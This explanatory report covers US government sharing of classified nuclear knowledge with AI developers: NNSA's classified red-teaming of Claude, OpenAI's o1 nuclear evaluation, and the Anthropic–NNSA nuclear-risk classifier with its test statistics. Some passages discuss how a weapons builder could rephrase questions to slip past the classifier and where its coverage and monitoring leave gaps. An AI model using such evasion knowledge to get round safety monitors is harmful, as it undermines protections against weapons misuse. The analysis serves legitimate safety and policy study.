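# Government sharing of classified weapons knowledge with AI developers to calibrate safeguards

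## How weapons knowledge is kept secret and why AI safeguards may need it

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop the models from helping anyone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They train the models to refuse some requests, and some companies also run separate software that monitors conversations for signs of misuse. Governments have studied these weapons for decades and keep much of what they know secret. In the past few years, they have begun to share some of that knowledge, or something derived from it, with the companies. In the main example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, has worked with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

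An AI developer has to decide which questions about nuclear physics or microbiology its model may answer. Anthropic points out that the physics behind power reactors also applies to weapons, so a model that is too cautious might refuse engineering coursework, while one that is too permissive could help someone dangerous. Many questions are easy to sort, but one that looks like coursework may touch a step that has held back weapons programs, and one that sounds alarming may be of no use in building a weapon. The people best able to tell these questions apart work in or for government weapons programs, and the law may forbid them to share what they know.

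*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, extends the prohibition to information that is already public. A person with access to nuclear secrets who finds what may be one in the open literature "must not confirm or expand upon" its accuracy or its secret status. According to the regulation, a comment can do more damage than the publication did, because it shows readers which of many published claims is true. A model trained on published text will often restate it, so a weapons scientist who sees that a chatbot's answer is right cannot simply tell the developer. Correcting only the wrong answers would not help much either, because the developer could then infer that the uncorrected ones were right.

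### Ordinary classified information

Most U.S. government secrecy is based on presidential orders. Lauren Harper's post on the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), names nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as the most notable exception. The general rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Energy Department's nuclear regulations still cited in July 2026.

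The order sets three classification levels based on the harm officials expect from a leak. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. An official with the proper authority must make the decision and be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and the government must own it, control it or have helped produce it. The order doesn't cover results that a university laboratory obtains independently with private money.

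To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance (an agency's finding, after vetting, that the person is eligible), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know". The order defines need to know as a finding within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific information to carry out or assist in an authorized governmental function. A company therefore cannot declare its own need. An agency has to accept that making a commercial chatbot safer assists the government's work, which is plausible for an agency with a non-proliferation mission. Agencies must also establish the need before they begin the clearance process, so a developer cannot have a few engineers vetted in case it proves useful later.

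The order's rules on derived documents matter a good deal for AI safeguards. Anyone who summarizes or paraphrases a secret has to carry its marking over to the new text. Most classification decisions are of this derivative kind. Harper reports 49 million of them in 2017, the last year with usable figures, against 58,501 original decisions. The order also tells officials to prepare, whenever practicable, a version at the lowest possible level or in unclassified form. But officials may classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals. A list of warning signs for nuclear misuse is such a collection, so whoever writes one has to check the whole list as well as each entry.

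### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear secrets, and Executive Order 13526 does not change that. The Act's category for them, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

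Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Restricted Data is different because its definition covers "all" data on the subjects it names. The Code of Federal Regulations treats new information that fits the definition as secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has ruled on it, which lawyers and historians call being "born secret". In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper on restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) describe this as the nearest American precedent for classifying research done outside government. They also warn that a ban on publishing AI research would probably count as a prior restraint on speech, which courts presume unconstitutional.

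"Born secret" is slightly too strong a term for private work. The department may classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision. A company that tests its own model on nuclear questions without a government contract would seem to produce information of this kind, which would not normally become secret unless the department classified it.

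Under the regulation, the department presumes to be unclassified basic science, generic weapons effects, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made. It presumes that the details of critical steps in making those materials are Restricted Data. A student and a weapons builder could both ask about the same process, and the difference would be how much detail the answer gave. When considering new information, the director also weighs whether it is already widely known, whether it would help a terrorist or a foreign weapons program, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion or economic growth. An AI developer choosing what its model may say has to weigh much the same factors without the director's knowledge of what is secret.

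Senior officials decide what can be released, so a laboratory scientist cannot release a fact just because he or she thinks it is harmless. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which contains the Act, the test is whether publication would pose "undue risk to the common defense and security". For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments decide jointly, and the President settles any disagreement.

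Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government can classify its own work on biological weapons, but the executive order bars it from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology is in published papers that anyone, including an AI developer, can read.

### How a private firm can get access

Private firms regularly receive government secrets, mostly as contractors, and AI companies already work in classified settings. In May 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such an agreement does not give a company's safeguards team a need to know about weapon design,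 because need to know applies to specific information.

To share ordinary classified information with a company, an agency usually brings the company into a project, clears particular employees, and makes sure the company protects the material as well as the government would. Access to Restricted Data requires authorization under the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department can authorize its own contractors and licensees. The Act also lets it give access to employees of Defense Department contractors once the Defense Department has vetted them and certified that their duties require it. An AI company could in principle gain access by either route.

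The Energy Department can also issue access permits for Restricted Data, but these are of little use for calibrating AI safeguards. The department's definition of who may hold a permit, in the copy FindLaw publishes, includes corporations and partnerships. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) excludes from these permits both Top Secret information and anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The remaining information is of interest to the civilian nuclear industry, but much less so to someone trying to catch a would-be bomb builder.

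The executive order also has an emergency clause, under which an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance in response to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. The disclosure must be as small as possible, and the information stays classified afterwards. An agency might use the clause to warn a developer about a particular user, but it is a poor basis for a safeguard that has to run every day. The regulations may also change. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule issued in 2026, would add conditional expiry dates to parts of the department's regulations, including those on access permits and nuclear classification, unless the department extends them. The Act would remain in force even if those parts expired.

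### Classifiers and calibration

A safeguard classifier is an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter, which sorts email without the owner having to read each message. The developer can use the label to block an answer as it is being written or to send the conversation to a reviewer.

Two rates describe how well a classifier works: the detection rate, which is the share of concerning conversations it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of benign conversations it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that users hold 10,020 conversations on nuclear topics, of which 20 are concerning and 10,000 are benign. If the classifier flags 18 of the concerning conversations and 100 of the benign ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Even with these seemingly good rates, only 18 of its 118 flags,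 about 15%, are correct, because benign conversations far outnumber concerning ones.

A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to flag it. Suppose the developer raises the threshold, and the classifier now flags 14 of the concerning conversations and 20 of the benign ones. The false positive rate falls to 0.2%, and about 41% of the flags are now correct. But the detection rate drops to 70%, and the classifier misses six concerning conversations instead of two. Calibration means choosing a threshold so that the safeguard catches dangerous requests without stopping legitimate ones. The right threshold depends partly on what a flag does, because a mistaken flag that only prompts a second look does far less harm than one that cuts off a physics student.

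Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can be misleading when concerning conversations are this rare. In the first setting the classifier is 99% accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 20 conversations are concerning. A developer without weapons expertise can label test conversations by their vocabulary or apparent intent and measure its classifier against those labels, but the classifier may score well even if the labels are wrong. If the developer doesn't recognize that a dull technical question matters, it will label the question benign and count letting it through as a success. Weapons knowledge is therefore useful both for writing the rule that the classifier follows and for labeling the examples used to test it.

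### Four things a government can give

A government that wants to help AI developers calibrate their safeguards can give them the secrets themselves, a list derived from the secrets, a verdict on a model's answers, or only a summary of test results.

| What the government gives | What the developer can do with it | What the developer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The secrets | Write its own rules and check its own labels | Little, if the disclosure is complete |
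| A derived list | Build a classifier and run it on any number of conversations | That the list covers the right things |
| A verdict | Correct the cases that officials examined | The reasons, and how they extend to other cases |
| A summary of results | Decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards | Which answers caused concern, and why |

Giving developers the secrets could restrict where they can run their safeguards, although it sounds like the most useful option. The Code of Federal Regulations counts as classified matter anything, in physical or electronic form, that contains or reveals classified information. A classifier built directly on Restricted Data might meet that description. The developer could then not run it among uncleared staff on the ordinary servers that handle the public's conversations. Cleared employees could still use what they had learned to judge test results,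 but would have to keep it out of the product.

A derived list avoids this problem if it is written to reveal no secrets. Governments have made such lists for their own use. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a booklet that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, helps readers spot documents that may contain nuclear secrets but lack the proper marking. It describes itself as an awareness tool that gives no authority to declassify anything. The risk indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier are a similar kind of list. Such a list can also be shared with uncleared people without being made public. The Energy Department lets only people with a need to know see unclassified material that contains topics from its classification guides.

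A developer who receives a verdict learns which side of the line something falls on, but not where the line is. Officials can give a verdict on a single answer, a batch of labeled test conversations or a whole model. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes whole-model verdicts for cyber capabilities. A June 2026 order calls for a classified benchmark, and the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Verdicts on single answers help more with calibration, since they supply labels that a developer cannot produce alone. But enough of them, on questions that differ only slightly, would begin to reveal where the line is, so officials have to limit how many they give or how similar the questions are.

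A summary of test results is the easiest of the four to share. A developer can be reassured by a finding that the model gave no significant help, and knows to act if it gave some, but can't tell from either finding which conversations to flag. An agency can also combine some of the four, for example by supplying a list and then judging how the resulting classifier labeled a set of test prompts.

Whoever decides which AI answers are too dangerous to give seems to need the underlying weapons knowledge, because otherwise they cannot tell whether they have drawn the line in the right place. But the officials who have that knowledge do not run the models, and AI developers are mostly not allowed to have it.

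## The nuclear agency's tests of Claude in a top-secret system

NNSA's work with Anthropic started with tests of whether Claude could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The agency ran them inside a classified computer system, where its experts could check Claude's answers against what they knew, without telling Anthropic any secrets. The agency gave Anthropic general findings and advice and, about a year later, the list of risk indicators that the company used to build its nuclear classifier. Most of the public detail about the tests comes from Anthropic, which does not publish the results.

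### How the tests began

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. In its August 2025 post about the classifier, Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with NNSA "last April". That has to mean April 2024, because the post also describes a year of testing. But in the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic dated a "formal partnership" to February 2024. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the safety tests it went through.)

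The February and April dates could both be right. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, a news report from shortly after the November 2024 election, says that NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it produce harmful output) in April. The two sides probably reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, although this is an inference from the dates. Getting a commercial model onto a classified system could easily take two months.

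NNSA moved from testing Claude 3 Sonnet to testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced in June 2024. The work was then a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a top-secret environment before. The term "top secret" comes from Axios, while Anthropic's own post mentions only "a secure environment".

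Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios that the federal government had "unique expertise" for evaluating some national security risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. NNSA and Anthropic began the work about six months before President Biden issued a national security memorandum telling the Energy Department and other agencies to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings.

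A second Axios report, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), describes the purpose differently. It says the partners had spent over a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments. An agency that wants to use Claude for secret work needs to know whether its data will stay protected, whereas the red teaming examined what a member of the public might get out of Claude. The two aims may have overlapped, since Anthropic was also selling to the government. A week before the first Axios report, Anthropic had announced an arrangement with AWS and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. In its system cards, however, Anthropic describes the partnership only as an evaluation of nuclear and radiological risk.

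Axios reported in 2024 that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration. This one continued after both the change and the end of the pilot. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, and in a February 2026 system card it described the partnership as ongoing.

### What went into the secure system and what came out

Because the NNSA tested Claude inside a classified system, Anthropic did not need to receive any secrets. If the tests had taken place on Anthropic's website, an expert's question about a particular step in making a weapon could have revealed that the agency considers the step important, and a note that Claude had answered correctly could have confirmed a secret. Inside a classified system, the expert can ask the question, compare the answer with classified knowledge and keep a record of both. Talking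 to a model does not change it, so the questions would not reach the public version of Claude unless somebody used them to train it.

Anthropic says in its post that NNSA staff did the red teaming, but not who wrote the questions or graded the answers. NNSA staff most likely did both, perhaps with help from the Energy Department's laboratories, because only people with access to the secrets could judge the answers against them. Anthropic might have had cleared employees in the room, but nothing in its account suggests this.

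Anthropic also does not say, in its system cards' short account of the nuclear tests, which version of Claude NNSA tested. When Anthropic tests its models on biology, it often uses a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. This shows what the model can do, while a test of the ordinary version shows what a user could get past the refusals. A model that knows a lot but refuses well may pass the second kind of test, so even a published finding of "no significant help" would have been hard to interpret without knowing the version.

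About the test results, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that "NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance". The card contains no example of either. A metric could be the share of questions on which Claude gave serious help. Anthropic could learn from that whether it had a problem, but not what its safeguards should detect.

The risk indicators filled part of this gap. Anthropic says NNSA drew on its red teaming when it prepared them, so the tests seem to have helped NNSA decide what to list as well as measure Claude. For about a year before that, if Anthropic's account is complete, the company had findings about its models but no government description of the conversations it should try to catch.

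Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. In 2025 it offered its approach to building the classifier to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and hoped that any developer could use it "in partnership with NNSA". Other companies would need their own arrangement with the agency to do the same, because Anthropic cannot give them the expertise of NNSA's staff.

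### What Anthropic says in its system cards

Anthropic does not run its own nuclear evaluations of its models. In the Opus 4 card, it says it concentrates on biological risks, especially pandemics, and relies on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the card's short nuclear paragraph, Anthropic gives the February 2024 date, states that "we do not publish the results of these evaluations", and adds that the results inform safety measures it develops with the agency.

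Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, repeat the earlier card's paragraph almost word for word. Anthropic removed a duplicated "internally" from the first sentence and added a link to its post about the nuclear classifier, but did not change the description of what NNSA shares.

The cards for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 contain nearly identical paragraphs describing a partnership with NNSA to evaluate "our AI models". The paragraphs do not state that NNSA tested any of these three models in particular, or that it did so before release. They also do not indicate whether the results got worse as the models became more capable. NNSA may well have tested each one, but the cards are evidence only that the partnership continued.

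Anthropic is much more open about biology. In the Opus 4 card, for example, it reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic compared this ratio of about 2.5 with the fivefold increase that it thought would create significant additional risk. It withholds some thresholds and results, but readers can still follow the main argument and disagree with it.

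This difference matters because Anthropic's criteria for how strongly it had to protect its models covered nuclear weapons. The company sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and a model reached the threshold for the third level if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 with third-level protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, and the evidence it discusses concerns biological weapons. NNSA's findings on nuclear weapons might have been reassuring, or they might also have supported third-level protections.

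There are good reasons to withhold detailed nuclear results. Scores by topic would show a would-be weapons builder where Claude's answers are reliable, and the builder could trust those scores because they came from people who know the right answers. These reasons apply less clearly to basic facts about the tests, such as which models NNSA examined and when.

By July 2026, the nuclear paragraph no longer appeared in its usual place. In the Claude Opus 5 card, the section on weapons evaluations covers only chemical and biological risk, as do its thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, whereas the Opus 4.6 card had one threshold for all four kinds of weapon. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing severe risks from its models, took effect between the two cards, on February 24. Anthropic presents CB-1 and CB-2 as thresholds under that policy.

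The new policy may therefore explain why the heading disappeared, but the US government also broke with Anthropic in 2026, which could have affected what the company wrote about a government partner. The missing heading is weak evidence that the tests stopped, and the Opus 4.6 card is firmer evidence that they were still going on in February.

The Opus 4.6 card still described the testing partnership as current in February 2026, though another statement could suggest that the work had ended earlier. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department initiative to use AI in science. When Anthropic announced that it was joining, it listed the nuclear classifier among "past projects" with the department, next to the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Anthropic and NNSA may have finished developing the classifier while the evaluations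 went on.

### OpenAI's test without classified information

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) states that the company did not use or access US classified information or Restricted Data when it evaluated the model in December 2024, and that this limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. The company adds that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models for national security risks, but OpenAI evidently did not think this was enough for nuclear weapons.

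In the main part of the evaluation, nine radiological and nuclear specialists talked with the model. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in industry and government. They studied OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz to confirm they understood them. They then used a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, tried to get its help making a weapon, and rated each conversation against the four levels.

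The experts gave 32 of the 42 conversations a final rating of Low and the other 10 a rating of Medium. Four had first been rated High, so additional experts reviewed them and lowered all four to Medium or Low. The version of o1 with safety training refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of Low for this kind of weapon.

The review procedure had a weakness that classified access might have reduced. OpenAI sent a conversation to additional experts only if the first rating was High or above. These experts could correct a first expert who had been too alarmed, but one who missed an important detail would probably have rated the answer Low, and nobody would have looked at it again. Some of the nine may have learned secrets in government jobs, but they could hardly have used them in ratings that went to a private company.

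OpenAI also gave o1 two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and nuclear security fellow at MIT. One set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, focused on topics relevant to non-proliferation, and the released version of o1 did 20% better on it than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down, and the released o1 scored 70% on it. These scores are useful for comparing models, but without access to classified information OpenAI could not work out how close a model that scores 70% comes to giving real help with a weapon.

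OpenAI concluded that the released o1 could not meaningfully help develop nuclear or radiological weapons, and repeated that its assessment was limited by what the company could test. OpenAI was fairly candid about this limit, and its account is in some ways more informative than Anthropic's.

| | NNSA's tests of Claude | OpenAI's tests of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who questioned the model | NNSA staff | Nine specialists recruited by OpenAI |
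| Knowledge they could use | Classified and public | Public and other unclassified |
| Version of the model | Not given in the system cards | Mainly one without refusal training |
| What the developer learned | High-level metrics and guidance | Every conversation, rating and score |
| What the public learned | That the tests took place | Totals, scores and the main limitation |

OpenAI could read every conversation and use them all to improve its safeguards, while Anthropic relied on people who knew more but told it less. A developer could in principle do both, using its own unclassified tests to find and fix obvious problems and NNSA's tests to look for problems that outside experts would miss. Anthropic reports only NNSA's tests in its system cards for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

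### Whether Claude has anything dangerous to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the exercise addresses a real danger. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, reports that she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theater. In an excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website, she argues that a large language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

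Her premise is plausible for government files. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lists the model's training data sources as the public internet, non-public data from third parties, work by labeling services and contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use in training, and data the company generated. Nothing in the list suggests that anyone supplied classified weapons data. But published text can contain information that the government still treats as secret, and a model could learn it without its developer noticing.

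A model may also become more useful to a weapons builder without learning any secrets. OpenAI saw a significant improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview, an early version of o1, on the 87 expert questions, which a university specialist had written without classified information. Its experts also rated ten conversations with o1 as Medium. The help they saw was limited, since no conversation kept its High rating, but o1 is now an old model.

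Users can also bring their own knowledge. The Opus 4 card described Anthropic's fourth safety level as concerning models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, for instance by speeding up its existing work. An engineer in such a program might describe a problem to Claude and ask for a calculation or code. Claude could help without knowing any secrets, so a classifier that could flag the conversation would still be useful even if Claude's training data contained none.

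Khlaaf's argument is stronger as a caution about what the tests can show. If NNSA found that Claude gave no serious help, the model might have lacked the knowledge, and the finding would then be weak evidence about whether the same questions would reveal a risk in a more capable model. If NNSA found that Claude did give serious help, Khlaaf was wrong about what a model can do with its training data. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. NNSA decided to prepare risk indicators after a year of testing, but it could have done so because it had seen something worrying or to be ready for future models.

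### NNSA's cloud for nuclear secrets

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had established a cloud environment with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, which is Restricted Data classified at the Secret level. A cloud environment lets people at different sites share computing power and tools over a network. NNSA described its environment as the first with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, and said it would connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites.

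The agency lists product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, and secure data analytics among the cloud's uses. The cloud will also support NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, said at an AWS event in Washington that NNSA had been a leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it models thermonuclear detonations, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. But companies now invest far more in AI than the government does, he said, and an agency that takes five to seven years to buy something cannot keep up. Williams sees the cloud as a way for agencies to get industry's tools as they improve.

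The cloud may be unrelated to the tests of Claude, although AWS also helped to prepare Claude for government use in 2024. NNSA began testing Claude about two years before it announced the cloud, and Axios described the setting of those tests as top secret, a higher level than Secret. NNSA does not list testing commercial AI models among the new system's uses.

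## The nuclear-risk classifier of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier it had developed with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier monitors users' conversations with Claude, whereas NNSA's earlier tests had measured what Claude could do when experts questioned it.

### From NNSA's list to a working classifier

After its year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic what the company calls a "carefully curated set of nuclear risk indicators". The indicators are meant to separate conversations that may concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. By then, the agency's staff had seen many conversations in which someone with weapons knowledge tried to get help from a chatbot, experience they could not have gained from older guides to classified documents.

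NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic does not name the level, but the list was probably unclassified, perhaps with limits on who could see it, because the classifier runs on public traffic.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. A developer can do this in at least two ways. It can give the indicators to a language model as written instructions and have it score each conversation against them. Or it can write many example conversations, some that match the indicators and some that don't, and train a model to tell them apart. Anthropic did not say in its post which method it used. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts (conversations written for the purpose) both to train and to test the classifier, which would suggest the second method, but Anthropic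 itself mentions using them only in a test.

NNSA also gave Anthropic some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier based on NNSA's comments and repeated the process. Anthropic does not say how many rounds there were or what the national laboratories contributed.

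NNSA thus gave Anthropic both a derived list of indicators and verdicts on particular cases, and the verdicts were probably needed to make the list usable. An indicator is a short description that an engineer without weapons training could easily read too broadly or too narrowly. If an indicator mentioned unusual interest in some kind of equipment, for example, the engineer would have to guess how much interest is unusual. A wrong guess would mislabel some of the test prompts, and NNSA's staff could spot the errors without explaining the reasoning behind the indicator.

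### Why Anthropic invented its test conversations

Anthropic writes that the hardest part of the project was that a national security agency and a private company each had information it could not give the other. Testing the classifier the obvious way, by asking weapons experts to label real conversations about nuclear topics, would have meant handing users' private conversations to the agency. Most of those users would have been students, engineers or people following the news.

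NNSA could not simply hand over the records of its red teaming either, because they might contain secrets.

The synthetic prompts avoided both problems. No user had written them, so Anthropic could send them to NNSA, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that Anthropic generated them to protect privacy. Anthropic based them on examples NNSA had been willing to release, so they were unlikely to contain secrets. NNSA's verdicts also revealed little. When the agency agreed that a prompt was concerning, it confirmed that the subject was sensitive, which Anthropic already knew from the list, but not that any technical statement was true.

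The drawback of this solution is that NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the examples and judged the results. If the agency left a route to a weapon off the list, either because even a hint would have revealed too much or because nobody had thought of it, the examples would probably have omitted it too. The classifier could then have scored very well while missing every conversation about that route. A high score is therefore good evidence that Anthropic turned the list into software faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the list covers the right things, which Anthropic has to trust NNSA to ensure.

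Invented prompts also tend to be clearer than real conversations. People who set out to write a concerning prompt usually write a recognizable one, while real users may ask half a question, change the subject, or have a purpose that the text doesn't reveal. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples and that actual traffic was "more complex and surprising".

### What Anthropic and NNSA have not disclosed

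Anthropic's post does not include the indicators, presumably because a weapons builder who had the list could rephrase questions to avoid matching it, and might also learn something from what NNSA chose to include.

Anthropic also has not said how the classifier uses the list. The classifier might flag a conversation based on a single indicator or require several together, and it might consider Claude's answers as well as the user's questions. The company has not disclosed what threshold it set for a flag or how it weighed missed conversations against false flags.

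It is not entirely clear what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Semafor wrote that the classifier can block concerning conversations, and Salem (2025), in the trade-press report *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, also described blocking. Anthropic's post mentions only identifying, monitoring and flagging. Semafor's example of a concerning conversation was about building nuclear reactors, although nuclear energy is among the subjects that Anthropic wants to let through. Anthropic could accept many more false flags if a flag led only to further review than if it blocked an answer.

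### The test results

In tests on the synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, produced no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic calls these results preliminary. Axios first reported that the remaining 5.2% were benign conversations mislabeled as harmful, then corrected the story to say they were harmful conversations mislabeled as benign.

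The make-up of the test set can be calculated from these three rates. (Anthropic did not publish the calculations here and below, which are arithmetic on its figures.) With no false positives, every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so the harmful prompts must have been 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the total. For a set of 300 prompts, that gives roughly the following numbers.

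| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

If FedScoop is right, the real set was slightly larger. A set of 316 prompts, including 231 harmful ones of which the classifier missed 12, would reproduce the published rates to the decimal place, as would a few similar sizes. The differences are too small to affect anything that follows.

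The 96% accuracy figure, which Anthropic put near the top of its announcement and most news reports repeated, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In this set the share was 73%, so a classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate. If only half the prompts had been harmful, the actual classifier would have been 97.4% accurate with the same error rates.

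The absence of false positives rests on only about 81 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such prompts would still have about a 44% chance (0.99 to the power of 81) of getting all 81 right. At a false positive rate of about 3.6%, that chance falls to 5%, so the test rules out a higher rate with 95% confidence but gives little information about where below 3.6% the rate lies. To show in the same way that the rate was under 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a single mistake.

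The detection rate is somewhat more certain because it was measured on more prompts. With 219 harmful prompts, a measured rate of about 95% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91% to 97% on similar prompts. But someone trying to build a weapon would have a reason to disguise their questions, and the classifier would probably catch a smaller share of those than of the test prompts.

These calculations also assume that the final test used new prompts. Anthropic revised the classifier after each round of comments from NNSA, and did not say in its post whether it wrote new prompts for the last round. If it reused prompts that it had just revised the classifier to handle, the results would make the classifier look better than it is. Developers usually prevent this by setting some examples aside until the end, and Anthropic may have done so.

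### Why rare conversations are hard to find

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost no conversations with Claude are. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as "rare but high-stakes", and those about building a weapon must be much rarer. Anthropic has not published their frequency, so the following figures are invented.

If 10 conversations in a million were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would catch 9 or 10 of the concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, even though the assumed false positive rate is far lower than Anthropic's test could have demonstrated. The table shows how the result changes with that rate.

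| Assumed false positive rate | False flags per million conversations | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 or 10 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 or 10 | about half |

For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one benign conversation in 100,000. A test with a few hundred prompts cannot demonstrate a false-positive rate this low, so the evidence has to come from deployment.

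The calculation makes the classifier look a little worse than it should because it treats all benign conversations alike. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear physics, and a classifier looking for signs of weapons development should almost never flag a recipe or a cover letter. Suppose that 1,000 of the million conversations are about nuclear subjects, including the same 10 concerning ones, and that the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest. Even at the 3.6% rate that the test could not rule out, it would raise only about 36 false flags. Roughly one flag in five would be correct, and a reviewer could easily check them all.

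The share of flags that are correct therefore depends heavily on how the classifier behaves on the enormous number of conversations unrelated to nuclear subjects. The benign prompts in the test were probably nearly all about nuclear subjects, since they were meant to check that the classifier could tell harmless nuclear discussions from dangerous ones. If so, the test did not measure how the classifier behaves on other subjects.

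### What happened on real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. Anthropic did not give the percentage, but Axios described it as a limited amount.

The share of conversations monitored matters as much as the detection rate. If the classifier monitored a random tenth of all conversations and caught 94.8% of the concerning ones among them, it would catch only about 9.5% of the concerning conversations on Claude as a whole. Other safeguards, including Claude's own training to refuse, would have to deal with the rest. A limited deployment is still a sensible way to find out how a new classifier behaves.

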